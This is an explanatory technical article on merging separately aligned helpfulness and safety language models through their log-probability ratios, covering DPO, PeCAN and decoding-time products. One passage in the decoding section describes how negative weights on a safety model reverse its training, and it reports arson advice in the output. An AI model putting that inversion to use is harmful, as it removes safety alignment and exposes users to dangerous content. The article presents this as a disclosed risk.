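# Combining separately aligned language models into one training objective through their log-probability ratios

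## How a tuned model's probabilities can stand in for a reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Alignment is a later stage of training that shifts these probabilities towards responses people want. Developers often align a model for one quality at a time, so one copy might learn from judgements about helpfulness and another from judgements about safety. Combining the two means training a single model that keeps as much of both qualities as possible.

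Most ways of training that single model need a score for how good each response is, which usually comes from a separate network called an explicit reward model. A team may have a helpful model and a safe model but no reward model for either, perhaps because it downloaded both or tuned them by a method that never produces one. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) handles this case with a method called PeCAN (Preference-based Constrained Alignment via Dualization), which recovers a score from each tuned model by comparing that model's probabilities with those of the model it started from.

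The helpfulness model and the safety model are the component models, both tuned from the same reference model. The combined model is the single model trained from the components. If the safety model makes a certain refusal four times as likely as the reference model does, safety training presumably rewarded that refusal. The logarithm of this probability ratio, times a constant, is the implicit reward, and the implicit rewards of several components can be added. Under the right conditions, the implicit reward equals the missing score, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt.

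### Preferences as gaps in reward

Human feedback mostly arrives as comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to one prompt and picks the better. To turn picks into numbers, researchers use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ depends on the gap between their rewards:

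P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. The formula depends only on the gap, so adding ten to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the overall level of the rewards for that prompt.

The Bradley-Terry model is an idealisation, since it gives all annotators one shared reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) reports that annotators agreed 68% of the time in one early study of training on human feedback and 72% in another. The model treats such disagreement as noise around a common view, which poorly describes two groups who want different things.

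### Reward minus a penalty for drift

The simplest plan would be to maximise the reward and nothing else. Korbak and colleagues explain why this ruins a language model: the best solution puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring response, and it does so even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Earlier work on translation, summarisation and dialogue had already reported the symptoms, a loss of fluency and variety. The standard cure is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the usual measure of that movement is KL divergence. For two distributions p and q over responses,

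D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) )

The KL divergence of p from q is the average, over responses drawn from p, of the log of how much likelier each response is under p than under q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are identical (Gibbs' inequality). Swapping p and q generally changes it, because the samples then come from the other distribution.

The two directions of KL divergence can differ greatly. If the reference model gives a dangerous response a probability of 0.1 and safety training cuts this to one in a million, the response contributes 0.1 × ln(100,000), about 1.15, to D_KL(π_ref ‖ π), where π is the tuned model and the average is over samples from the reference model. It contributes almost nothing to D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over samples from the tuned model. As the tuned model's probability for the response falls towards zero, the first contribution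 grows without limit while the second approaches zero. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, sets out this asymmetry formally.

Alignment normally penalises D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), known as reverse KL. The penalty is heavy when the model produces text that is very unlikely under the reference model, and light when it stops producing something the reference model would produce. That suits safety training, which aims to remove certain outputs. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared reverse and forward KL on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and reverse KL did better, probably because forward KL kept the output more random than mathematical reasoning needs. That result comes from one small model on one kind of task, so it is weak evidence about safety. The direction matters here mainly because reverse KL gives the exponential formula on which everything below depends.

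With the penalty in place, the objective for each prompt is

J(π) = E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E_π is the average over responses drawn from π. The KL coefficient β sets how much extra reward it takes to justify a given departure from the reference model.

### The best model under that objective

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution step by step, though the result itself is older. Start by writing the penalty as an average under π, so that both terms sit inside one expectation:

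J(π) = E_π[ r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

E_π[ ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

Since r/β is the log of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

E_π[ ln( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

This is almost a KL divergence between π and the expression under it. The obstacle is that the values of π_ref exp(r/β) do not add up to one, so they do not form a probability distribution. Dividing them by their sum repairs that. Call the sum Z(x) and the repaired distribution π_r:

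Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

We now need to minimise D_KL(π ‖ π_r) − ln Z(x). Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference model, the reward and β, but not on π, so training cannot change it. By Gibbs' inequality, the KL divergence has a minimum of zero at π = π_r. The optimum is therefore π_r, and the maximum of J is β ln Z(x).

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. As an invented example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and β = 1.

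| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, careless | 0.50 | 0 | 0.21 | −0.84 |
| B, adequate | 0.40 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| C, careful | 0.10 | 2 | 0.32 | 1.16 |

Here Z(x) is about 2.33. The careful response's share has more than tripled, but the adequate response is still the most likely, because the reference model gave it four times the probability of the careful one and a reward gap of one is too small to reverse that. With β at 0.1, the same rewards would put more than 99.9% of the probability on C.

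### Running the formula backwards

The table's last column comes from inverting the formula. Take logarithms of both sides, multiply by β and rearrange:

r(x, y) = β ln( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. We can compute it without training by running the response through both models, adding up the log-probabilities that each assigns to the response's tokens, subtracting the reference model's total from the tuned model's, and multiplying by β.

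The second term is out of reach. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10^450 strings of 100 tokens alone. Even when the reward is known, Rafailov and colleagues note, estimating Z(x) is expensive. Fortunately a comparison between two responses to the same prompt does not need it, because β ln Z(x) appears in both rewards and subtraction removes it:

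r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β ln( π_r(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β ln( π_r(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) )

In the table, every implicit reward lies 0.84 below the true reward, which is ln Z(x), and the gaps between responses are exactly right.

The cancellation fails between prompts because each prompt has its own Z(x). Suppose every response to a second prompt has a reward of 2. Because the rewards are equal, the optimum equals the reference model and every implicit reward is zero. Response B in the table has a true reward of only 1 but an implicit reward of 0.16, so it ranks above these better responses. A fixed cut-off on the raw scores, such as "every response must score above 0.1", would therefore be meaningless. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by stating the safety requirement as an average gain over the reference model on the same prompts, where a shift that depends only on the prompt cancels.

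Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove that equivalent rewards produce the same preferences and the same optimal model. Each family of equivalent rewards has exactly one member of the form β ln(π/π_ref). The log ratio can therefore replace the reward both for modelling preferences and for finding the optimal model, and leaving Z(x) unknown does not affect the optimisation.

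### Direct Preference Optimization

The identity became widely used through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues. Before it, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) took two stages after the initial fine-tuning: fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model against it by trial and error. DPO replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with the log ratio of the model in training. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

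−ln σ( β ln( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β ln( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

averaged over the preference data. This is ordinary classification: the two log ratios act as scores, and training widens the gap between them in favour of the response people chose. Pairs that the current scores put in the wrong order get a larger weight in the update. No sampling takes place during training and no reward network appears at any point. DPO goes from preferences to a model, and combining component models uses the identity in the other direction, from a finished model to a reward.

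The experiments used language models with up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO beat the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm. In a film-review sentiment task, a classifier supplied the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could measure both reward and KL divergence directly. DPO earned more reward at every level of divergence than the other methods, including a version of PPO trained on the true reward. These results are good evidence that DPO balances reward against divergence well on average. However, a team combining models needs the log ratio of each response to match its reward, which the experiments did not test.

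DPO constrains only the gap between the two scores, so a negative implicit reward doesn't prove that a response is bad. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) points out that even the best response's score can fall during training as long as the gap keeps growing, and proposes a loss that also constrains the absolute values.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that DPO and RLHF pursue the same goal only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The table includes a case where this condition fails. People would prefer C to B 73% of the time, but the optimum still produces B more often. The paper's warning about behaviour is sound, because a log ratio measures gain over the reference model, and a good response can gain probability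 and still be rarer than a bad one. But its claim is too strong, because the identity doesn't depend on this condition. The substitution is algebra, and it gives the correct reward gap of one between C and B whichever of them is likelier.

### When the implicit reward is the right one

The identity always holds in the sense that any tuned model is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, provided the tuned and reference models both give every response some probability. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) cautions that this reward changes as the model trains, and that the identity does not tie it to any outside score. A team wants to know whether the finished model's implicit reward is the one behind the human judgements, and the identity does not establish this.

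The identity holds exactly only if tuning reached the optimum. The derivation lets π be any distribution, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are pairs of prompts and responses. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that when the network cannot express the true reward, DPO settles on an approximation that depends on how often each comparison occurs in the data. Limited data is another obstacle. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) notes that it is unrealistic to expect exact equality for every prompt and response from supervised learning, which can at best promise accuracy on average over data like its training set. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) ties DPO to the optimum only on responses that the preference data covers. For any real model, the identity is best treated as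 an approximation that is least accurate on unfamiliar text.

Recovering the reward also requires knowing the KL coefficient β. Multiplying the reward r and β by the same positive number leaves the optimum unchanged, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* notes, so a model's probabilities determine only r/β. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 as a default and 0.5 for summarisation, and mistaking one for the other changes every implicit reward by a factor of five. This is harmless for a single model because the ranking of responses stays the same, but when two rewards are added, it changes the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Huang and colleagues tune both components with the same β for simplicity, and allow different values only where those values are known.

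Finally, the reference model has to cover the responses being scored. If it gives a response zero probability, the log ratio is undefined, and no reward, however high, can raise that response's probability above zero. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes alignment with a KL penalty as reweighting what the base model already supports. Strict zeros are rare in practice, since the softmax function at a language model's output gives every token some probability. But many responses are so unlikely that no reasonable number of samples would include them, and the formula still gives these a value that nothing in training has checked.

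### The route through explicit reward models

A team with comparison data and a larger budget would usually train explicit reward models instead of using the identity. It would use Bradley-Terry to fit one reward model, r, to the helpfulness comparisons and another, g, to the safety comparisons, then run reinforcement learning on r + λg minus the KL penalty, where λ is the safety weight. According to Gopalan and colleagues, the reinforcement learning stage requires repeatedly generating fresh samples, tuning several sensitive settings, and guarding against responses that exploit flaws in the reward. If the right λ is unknown, many methods alternate between training the model and adjusting λ. Huang and colleagues object that this repeats the step that takes the most compute and is often unstable.

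Explicit reward models have the advantage that a team can use them to score any response without knowing β or keeping a reference model. Their scores are no more comparable across prompts than implicit rewards are, because Bradley-Terry comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Implicit rewards can replace r and g in the sum, but the team still has to find λ.

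## Deriving the joint objective

Let π_r be the helpfulness model and π_g the safety model. We assume for now that the team tuned both with the same KL coefficient β. The joint objective is a weighted sum of the two implicit rewards minus one KL penalty for diverging from the reference model. Its exact solution is a product of the models' probabilities, each raised to an exponent. The exponents determine both the trade-off between helpfulness and safety and the solution's distance from the reference model.

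### Several rewards under one penalty

Take any number of component models π_i, with rewards r_i and weights w_i. For each prompt the objective is

J(π) = E_π[ Σ_i w_i r_i(x, y) ] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

A weighted sum of rewards is itself a reward, so the solution for a single reward applies unchanged:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( Σ_i w_i r_i(x, y) / β )

The sign ∝ means "proportional to" and leaves out the final division that makes the probabilities add up to one. Now replace each r_i with β ln(π_i/π_ref) + β ln Z_i(x). The β cancels, the exponential undoes the logarithm, and each Z_i(x) drops out in the final division. What remains is the product formula:

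π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) ∏_i ( π_i(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )^w_i

The combined model's probability for a response is proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by each component's probability ratio to the reference, raised to that component's weight. Dividing by the total over all responses makes the probabilities sum to one. If safety training made a response four times as likely and helpfulness training made it half as likely, setting both weights to one doubles the response's probability before that division.

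Huang and colleagues arrive at their weights through a constraint. PeCAN maximises helpfulness minus the KL penalty, on condition that the average safety score beats the reference model's by at least a safety margin b. The standard way to handle such a condition is to add λ times the surplus over the margin to the objective. The margin and the reference model's average score do not depend on π, so they have no effect on the best π for a given λ, and the reward reduces to r + λg. Helpfulness therefore has weight 1 and safety has weight λ, a price in units of helpfulness that PeCAN sets by minimising the dual function. With these weights the formula becomes

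π(y|x) ∝ π_r(y|x) ( π_g(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )^λ

The team could reach the same optimum by taking the finished helpfulness model as its new reference and tuning it on the reward λg with the same β. In theory, then, training for helpfulness first, for safety first or for both at once leads to the same model. In practice, tuning stops short of the optimum, so the order may still matter.

### What the sum of the weights controls

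Call the sum of the weights W and collect the powers of the reference model:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 − W) ∏_i π_i(y|x)^w_i

When W = 1, the reference model disappears and the optimum is a weighted geometric mean of the components. The objective simplifies in the same way. Putting the implicit rewards and the penalty inside one expectation gives, apart from a constant,

J(π) = −β [ Σ_i w_i D_KL(π ‖ π_i) + (1 − W) D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

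With W = 1 the last term vanishes, and maximising J means minimising a weighted sum of KL divergences from the combined model to the components. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that, for weights that sum to one, this weighted sum equals the KL divergence to the normalised geometric mean plus the constant −ln Σ_y ∏_i π_i(y|x)^w_i. The constant is zero when the components are identical and grows as they differ more. No choice of π can reduce it, so it is the smallest weighted sum that any single model can reach.

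The objective still penalizes divergence from the reference model when W is below one, but this term changes sign and rewards divergence when W is above one. PeCAN's weights sum to W = 1 + λ, so its objective rewards divergence whenever λ is positive.

Scaling the rewards and β by the same factor doesn't change the optimal policy, so PeCAN with λ = 1 is the same as giving each reward a weight of one half and halving β. The ratio between the weights sets the trade-off between the rewards, while increasing their sum at a fixed β lets the model move further from the reference model. A team that raises λ to get more safety therefore also weakens the KL penalty relative to the rewards, perhaps unintentionally.

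For a single component, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) show in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that raising its ratio to the power λ gives the optimum for a KL coefficient of β/λ, so an exponent of 2 halves the penalty. They tried a range of exponents on a 7-billion-parameter chat model asked how to make a fake credit card. At 0 the model gave instructions, at 1 it advised strongly against the idea, and at 10 it still objected but began to garble its words. *DeRaDiff* (2026), which applies the same method to diffusion models for images, reports the most stable and best results for exponents between 0 and 1. Both methods approximate the formula one generation step at a time, which may account for some of the damage at high exponents. But a large exponent also multiplies any errors in the log ratio, which is a reason for caution under any method.

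Weights that sum to more than one do less harm when the components' log-probability ratios have opposite signs, because the ratios partly cancel. The danger is greater when the components share a preference. Suppose both tuning runs raised the probability of a polite stock answer from 0.001 to 0.01 because both sets of annotators liked it. Before normalization, weights of one half each keep the probability at 0.01, while weights of one each raise it to 0.1, counting the same preference twice. If the two components were identical, weights of one each would reproduce that component's training at half the KL coefficient.

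### An example with three responses

The following invented case has one prompt, β = 1 and three possible responses: A is helpful but unsafe, B is helpful and safe, and C is a refusal.

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Helpfulness model | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Safety model | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Product, weights 1 and 1 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Product, weights ½ and ½ | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
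| Average of the probabilities | 0.40 | 0.345 | 0.255 |

Helpfulness training multiplied the three reference probabilities by 1.4, 0.8 and 0.3. Safety training multiplied them by 0.2, 1.5 and 2.25. With λ = 1, the combined factors are 0.28, 1.2 and 0.675, which turn the reference probabilities into 0.14, 0.36 and 0.135. Dividing these by their sum, 0.635, gives the fourth row.

B has a probability of 0.57 in the combined model, higher than in any of the three original models, although helpfulness training had made it slightly less likely. It ranks first because it is the only response whose probability neither component reduced severely. Weights of one half each give the same ranking but a smaller shift, with a KL divergence from the reference model of about 0.05, compared with 0.19 for λ = 1. The safety model alone has a divergence of 0.39, so weights that sum to more than one do not necessarily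 move the combined model further from the reference than its components.

The combined model still gives the unsafe answer, A, 22% of the time, compared with 10% for the safety model, because adding the rewards lets a gain in helpfulness offset a loss in safety. Raising λ to 2 reduces A to 3% and increases B to 62%, but refusals rise to 35%. Above a λ of about 3.4, refusal becomes the most likely response because safety training raised its probability by a larger factor than B's. The right λ depends on how many refusals the team will accept, which the formula can't determine.

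### Why multiplying differs from averaging

In the example, averaging the two models' probabilities leaves the unsafe response, A, in first place. The helpfulness model gives A a probability of 0.70, so A's average is at least 0.35 even if the safety model gives it a probability of zero. Strong support from one model is therefore enough under an average. Multiplying the probabilities requires reasonable support from both models, because a low probability from either one makes the product small.

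Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace this contrast to the direction of the KL divergence in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. The weighted geometric mean minimises the weighted sum of reverse KL divergences, D_KL(π ‖ π_i), and the plain average minimises the same sum with the arguments swapped, D_KL(π_i ‖ π). The average therefore has to assign probability to any response a component would produce, including unsafe ones, while the geometric mean can drop them.

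Chan and colleagues also point out that an average can never beat the better component on a test that a response either passes or fails, because the average model's pass rate is the average of the components' pass rates. In the example, the components produce B 24% and 45% of the time, so their average produces it 34.5% of the time. A product can beat the better component. In experiments that combined two prompts or two models, products mostly beat the best single component on tasks such as arithmetic problems and database queries, though not on multiple-choice questions. Taking the lower of the two probabilities, which is stricter still, did best overall. None of the tasks concerned safety. Multiplication favours whatever the components agree on, good or bad, so if both treat a dangerous request as harmless, their product will too.

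### Components tuned with different KL coefficients

The β cancelled in the derivation because the components and the combined model shared it. If component i used its own coefficient β_i, its reward is β_i ln(π_i/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and the exponent changes to w_i β_i/β:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) ∏_i ( π_i(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )^(w_i β_i / β)

For PeCAN, Huang and colleagues correct the exponents to β_r/β for helpfulness and λβ_g/β for safety. Suppose the team tuned the helpfulness model with β_r = 0.1 and the safety model with β_g = 0.5, and trains the combined model with β = 0.1. The correct exponents are then 1 and 5λ, not 1 and λ.

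The correction also matters when the components share the same β but the combined model uses a different one. Huang and colleagues tuned their components at β = 0.1 and trained combined models at both 0.1 and 0.025. At the lower value, the exponents are 4 and 4λ instead of 1 and λ, which makes the target far more aggressive. In the three-response example, halving the combined model's β while keeping λ = 1 doubles both exponents and moves the result to (0.07, 0.77, 0.16).

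A missing β_g matters less if the team plans to choose λ by testing, because only the product λβ_g enters the formula, and a search over λ will account for the unknown β_g. But the team still can't state a safety margin in units of the original safety score. A missing β_r leaves the strength of the helpfulness term unknown, and adjusting λ can't compensate for that.

### The same formula during generation

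*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes multi-objective decoding (MOD), which uses the product without further training. MOD runs all the component models on the prompt and the text so far. It scores each candidate next token by raising each model's probability to that model's weight and multiplying the results, then picks the token with the highest score. This is equivalent to adding the models' logits, the raw scores behind their probabilities, with the same weights. Because the weights sum to one, MOD does not need the reference model, but the component models must share a tokenizer.

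The procedure above is the greedy version of the full algorithm, which is a beam search that keeps several partial responses at once. At each step it extends each partial response by every possible token, scores each extension by the product of the components' probabilities for the whole text so far, and keeps the best few. It stops when the responses are complete or reach a length limit, and returns the highest-scoring completed response.

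MOD also covers some penalties other than reverse KL. Shi and colleagues write the penalty as the reference model's average of f(π/π_ref), where f is a convex function, and f(t) = t ln t gives reverse KL. For MOD to apply, the slope of f must have no finite value at t = 0, and f must be smooth and curved enough for the slope to be inverted. Reverse KL, forward KL and the Jensen-Shannon divergence meet these conditions, but total variation and chi-squared do not. When the slope is finite at zero, tuning may give a response a probability of zero, and we cannot work out from that how low its reward was.

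Shi and colleagues illustrate the failure with an example that has no penalty. One reward gives the first of four responses a score of 1 and the second −1, and the other reward does the reverse. Both rewards give one of the remaining responses ½ and the other 0. The response that scores ½ is the best compromise, but each component puts all its probability on the response its own reward scores highest. The components would be the same if the two remaining responses swapped scores, so no method that uses only the components can find the compromise. Some divergences that pass the condition also do not lead to a product. Forward KL, for example, leads to a weighted harmonic mean in MOD, so a team needs to know which penalty its components used.

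Weights in MOD may be negative as long as they sum to one. The helpfulness model alone had an average harmlessness score of −8.26. Giving it a weight of 5 and a safety model a weight of −4 lowered the score to −14.88, and the output included enthusiastic advice on arson. Anyone who can run both models can therefore reverse the safety training, which is a risk of releasing a safety model as a separate component.

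### Why token-by-token products miss the optimum

The product formula applies to whole responses. Sampling from it exactly runs into the same sum over every possible response that puts Z(x) out of reach. MOD and the method of Liu and colleagues apply the product at each token instead, and this gives a different distribution. With weights that sum to one, the exact probability of the next token s after a given prefix is

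π(s | prefix) ∝ ∏_i π_i(s | prefix)^w_i × V(prefix, s)

where V adds up the product ∏_i π_i(rest | prefix, s)^w_i over every way of finishing the response. For positive weights, V is 1 if the components agree about everything that follows, and it shrinks as they disagree. The token-level product leaves V out.

Suppose the helpfulness and safety models each begin half their answers with "I can't" and half with "Sure". After "I can't", they agree on the rest. After "Sure", the helpfulness model gives dangerous instructions 90% of the time and a harmless alternative 10% of the time, and the safety model does the opposite. With weights of one half each, the token-level product gives each opening 50%. The whole-response product gives "I can't" 62.5% and "Sure" 37.5%, because V is 1 after "I can't" and 0.6 after "Sure". Token-level combination doesn't account for a conflict until the text reaches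 it, when the opening is already fixed.

Chan and colleagues found a large gap between the token-level and whole-response products in a small test. They ran GPT-2, an early language model, on the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the probabilities. The token-level product gave too much weight to bland endings such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". To check which product was closer to the intended meaning, they scored the same 200 completions after an opening that asked for a physicist and author. Those scores correlated at 0.958 with the whole-response product and 0.090 with the token-level product. The test used one pair of prompts on one old model, so the size of the gap may not carry over. Liu and colleagues found that their token-level method behaved very similarly to retrained models, but they were moving between a reference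 model and its own tuned version, whose predictions differ less.

A team can narrow both gaps in MOD by using more compute during generation. Chan and colleagues generate many partial responses in parallel, weight them by how promising they are and copy the best. The result approaches the whole-response product as the number of parallel responses grows. *MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) trains a small value model for each objective to predict the eventual reward from a partial response. This training requires explicit reward models, so a team without them can't use the method. Adding the predictions together is also an approximation, because the ideal value for each objective assumes that the rest of the response will serve that objective alone.

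### What training one model saves

Combining two models during generation roughly doubles the decoding time and memory, as Liu and colleagues note. PeCAN's weights do not sum to one, so the reference model would also have to run, which would increase both further. Shi and colleagues reduce the memory needed by storing the components as small adapters on a shared base model, but every token still needs a pass through each component. Training a single combined model takes more computation at the start, but each response then takes the same computation as one from any other model of that size. Huang and colleagues report that training took about 15 hours per 7-billion-parameter model on one 48-gigabyte graphics card.

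Training also avoids the token-level problem. The component models score complete responses, and the combined model learns from the differences between those scores. Its target is therefore the whole-response product, and neither Z nor V is needed. How closely it approaches that target depends on the training data and the optimisation.

Training fixes the component weights, so the resulting model is less flexible than MOD, which can change them for every request. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the KL coefficient by trying many values during generation, then retraining only at the promising ones. A team could preview several values of λ in the same way, though the preview is least reliable on prompts where the components start out alike and diverge later.

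## Choosing and checking the component models and their reference

The product formula uses log-probabilities from the helpfulness model, the safety model and the reference model. It assumes that each component differs from the reference only through the tuning the team wants to keep. A team can ensure this by tuning both components itself, but if it downloads them, it has to check how closely they fit this assumption.

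For a team that does its own tuning, the preparation runs as follows:

1. Choose one reference model, save that exact checkpoint, and tune every component from it.
2. For each component, record the KL coefficient, the loss function, the number of training stages and the point at which training stopped.
3. Use the same tokenizer, prompt template and end-of-response token for all the models, in tuning and in scoring.
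4. Score each response whole, adding up the log-probabilities from its first token to its end-of-response token.
5. Check the resulting ratios on preference pairs that neither component saw in training.

Huang and colleagues prepared PeCAN's components in much this way. Their reference was a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model that gives both safe and unsafe answers. They ran DPO on it twice, once with the safety labels and once with the helpfulness labels from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset in which annotators marked the safer and the more helpful response in each pair. Both runs otherwise used the same settings, with three passes over the data, β = 0.1 and a maximum length of 512 tokens.

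### What each mismatch does to the ratio

Developers sometimes release a tuned model without the reference model it was tuned from. In this case, *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets the reference probability to one. The score is then the tuned model's own log-probability, which mostly measures how ordinary the text is. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested models tuned by DPO from a 13-billion-parameter reference. Leaving out the reference lowered accuracy at picking the better of two responses from 62.1% to 54.4% in one case, and from 58.8% to 44.6%, which is below chance, in another. *SimPO* (2024) likewise reports that DPO-trained models rank pairs at about chance when the score is their average log-likelihood.

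*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) found an exception. When the reward came from a strong model that had already been through preference training, such as Llama-3.1-Instruct, dropping the reference reduced accuracy little or not at all. That result applies to choosing among answers with a single reward, and dropping the reference is riskier when rewards are added together. If a team uses β ln π_i in place of β ln(π_i/π_ref) for two components with weights of one, the product formula raises the reference model's probability to the third power. Training would then push the combined model towards answers that were already likely under the reference, even if neither component had learned to prefer them.

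A prompt template is the fixed text that surrounds a user's question and marks where the answer begins. DPO scores the tuned model and the reference under the same template, so the ratio has its intended meaning only if both are still scored under that template. With an unfamiliar template, part of the ratio reflects the format's effect on each model. If two downloaded components use different templates, the team can score each component under its own template and the reference under both. The team can still add the resulting rewards because they are for the same question and answer.

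Models with different tokenizers split the same text in different places, so their token-by-token ratios don't line up. The totals for a whole response are still roughly comparable, since each is the log-probability of the same text. The match is only approximate because a model may spread its probability over several ways of splitting the text, and ordinary scoring counts just one of them. Components tuned from the same reference avoid this mismatch unless tuning added special tokens.

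The end-of-response token is easy to overlook. *Se-DPO* (2026) expresses the log ratio of a response as a sum of one term per token, so leaving out a token drops its term. Suppose safety tuning raised the chance of stopping after "I can't help with that" from 0.3 to 0.9. The end token alone then adds ln 3, about 1.1, to the log ratio. Without it, the score covers every response that begins with those words, including those that go on to help. Cutting off long responses has the same effect, because the score then covers only the opening.

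The component and the reference may use different end tokens. If the component ends its answers with a token to which the reference gives a probability of one in a million, that token adds nearly 14 to the log ratio of every finished response. This mostly cancels when both responses in a pair are complete, but if one is truncated, it can outweigh everything else in the difference between their log ratios.

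### When the KL coefficient is unknown or only nominal

Interpreting a recorded β requires knowing the loss it was used in. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes DPO with β = 5, fifty times the value in PeCAN's components, but its loss averages the log ratio over the response's tokens instead of summing it. The multiplier on the sum is therefore 5/50 = 0.1 for a response of 50 tokens and 5/500 = 0.01 for one of 500. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) accordingly treats the per-token and per-response coefficients as distinct quantities. A team using such a model should compute its reward as the loss did, as 5 times the average log ratio. It can add that reward to another one, but the exponents in the product formula no longer apply, because the multiplier changes with length.

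Even under the standard loss, the coefficient may describe the training settings better than it describes the finished model. When all annotators agree about a pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, and *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) shows that the optimal gap is infinite whatever β is. Conflicting labels would keep the gap finite, but in a dataset with one label per pair, like the one Huang and colleagues used, no pair has conflicting labels of its own. In practice, similar pairs with opposite labels, the learning rate and when training stops limit the gap.

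At the optimum, the gap between two responses' log ratios equals their reward gap divided by β. If training stops early, when every gap has reached half that size, the log ratios still recover the reward, but with a coefficient of 2β. Using the recorded β would halve that component's weight in the sum. In practice, models learn easy distinctions first, so the gaps reach different fractions of their optimal size and no single correction is exact.

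Several training stages cause a different problem. Suppose a developer tuned the reference on a reward r₁ with coefficient β₁, and then tuned the result, π₁, on r₂ with coefficient β₂ to get π₂. Apart from terms that depend only on the prompt,

ln( π₂(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r₁(x, y)/β₁ + r₂(x, y)/β₂

If a model was trained first on reward r₁ and then on r₂, the ratio of the final model to the original reference mixes the two rewards, and no choice of coefficient separates them. Suppose r₁ was general helpfulness and r₂ was safety. A team that adds this ratio to a separate helpfulness reward, intending it as a safety reward, counts helpfulness twice. If the team has the intermediate checkpoint π₁, it can recover r₂ alone by computing β₂ ln(π₂/π₁).

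Huang and colleagues' correction for unequal coefficients, which changes the exponents to β_r/β and λβ_g/β, does not solve either problem. Their algorithm uses β_r and β_g to search for λ and to generate pseudo-preferences, the labels that will train the combined model, but it takes both coefficients as known inputs and does not estimate them. It also assumes that each component is the optimum for one reward, one coefficient and the shared reference, so it does not cover a checkpoint whose training was stopped early or done in several stages.

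Where the coefficient is unknown, a team can estimate an effective one from preference pairs. Write ℓ_i(y) for component i's log ratio on response y. The Bradley-Terry model gives

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β_i [ ℓ_i(y₁) − ℓ_i(y₂) ] )

and the team picks the β_i that makes the held-out labels most probable. If annotators chose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when the log ratios differed by 10, the estimate would be about 0.1. This is a logistic regression with one unknown, so it needs little data. It corrects a uniform error such as the ideal early stopping above, but it can't separate mixed rewards or repair a ratio that ranks responses wrongly. The estimate also depends on the annotators, because noisier labels give a smaller coefficient. The two components need labels of similar quality if their estimates are to be comparable.

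### Checks before combining

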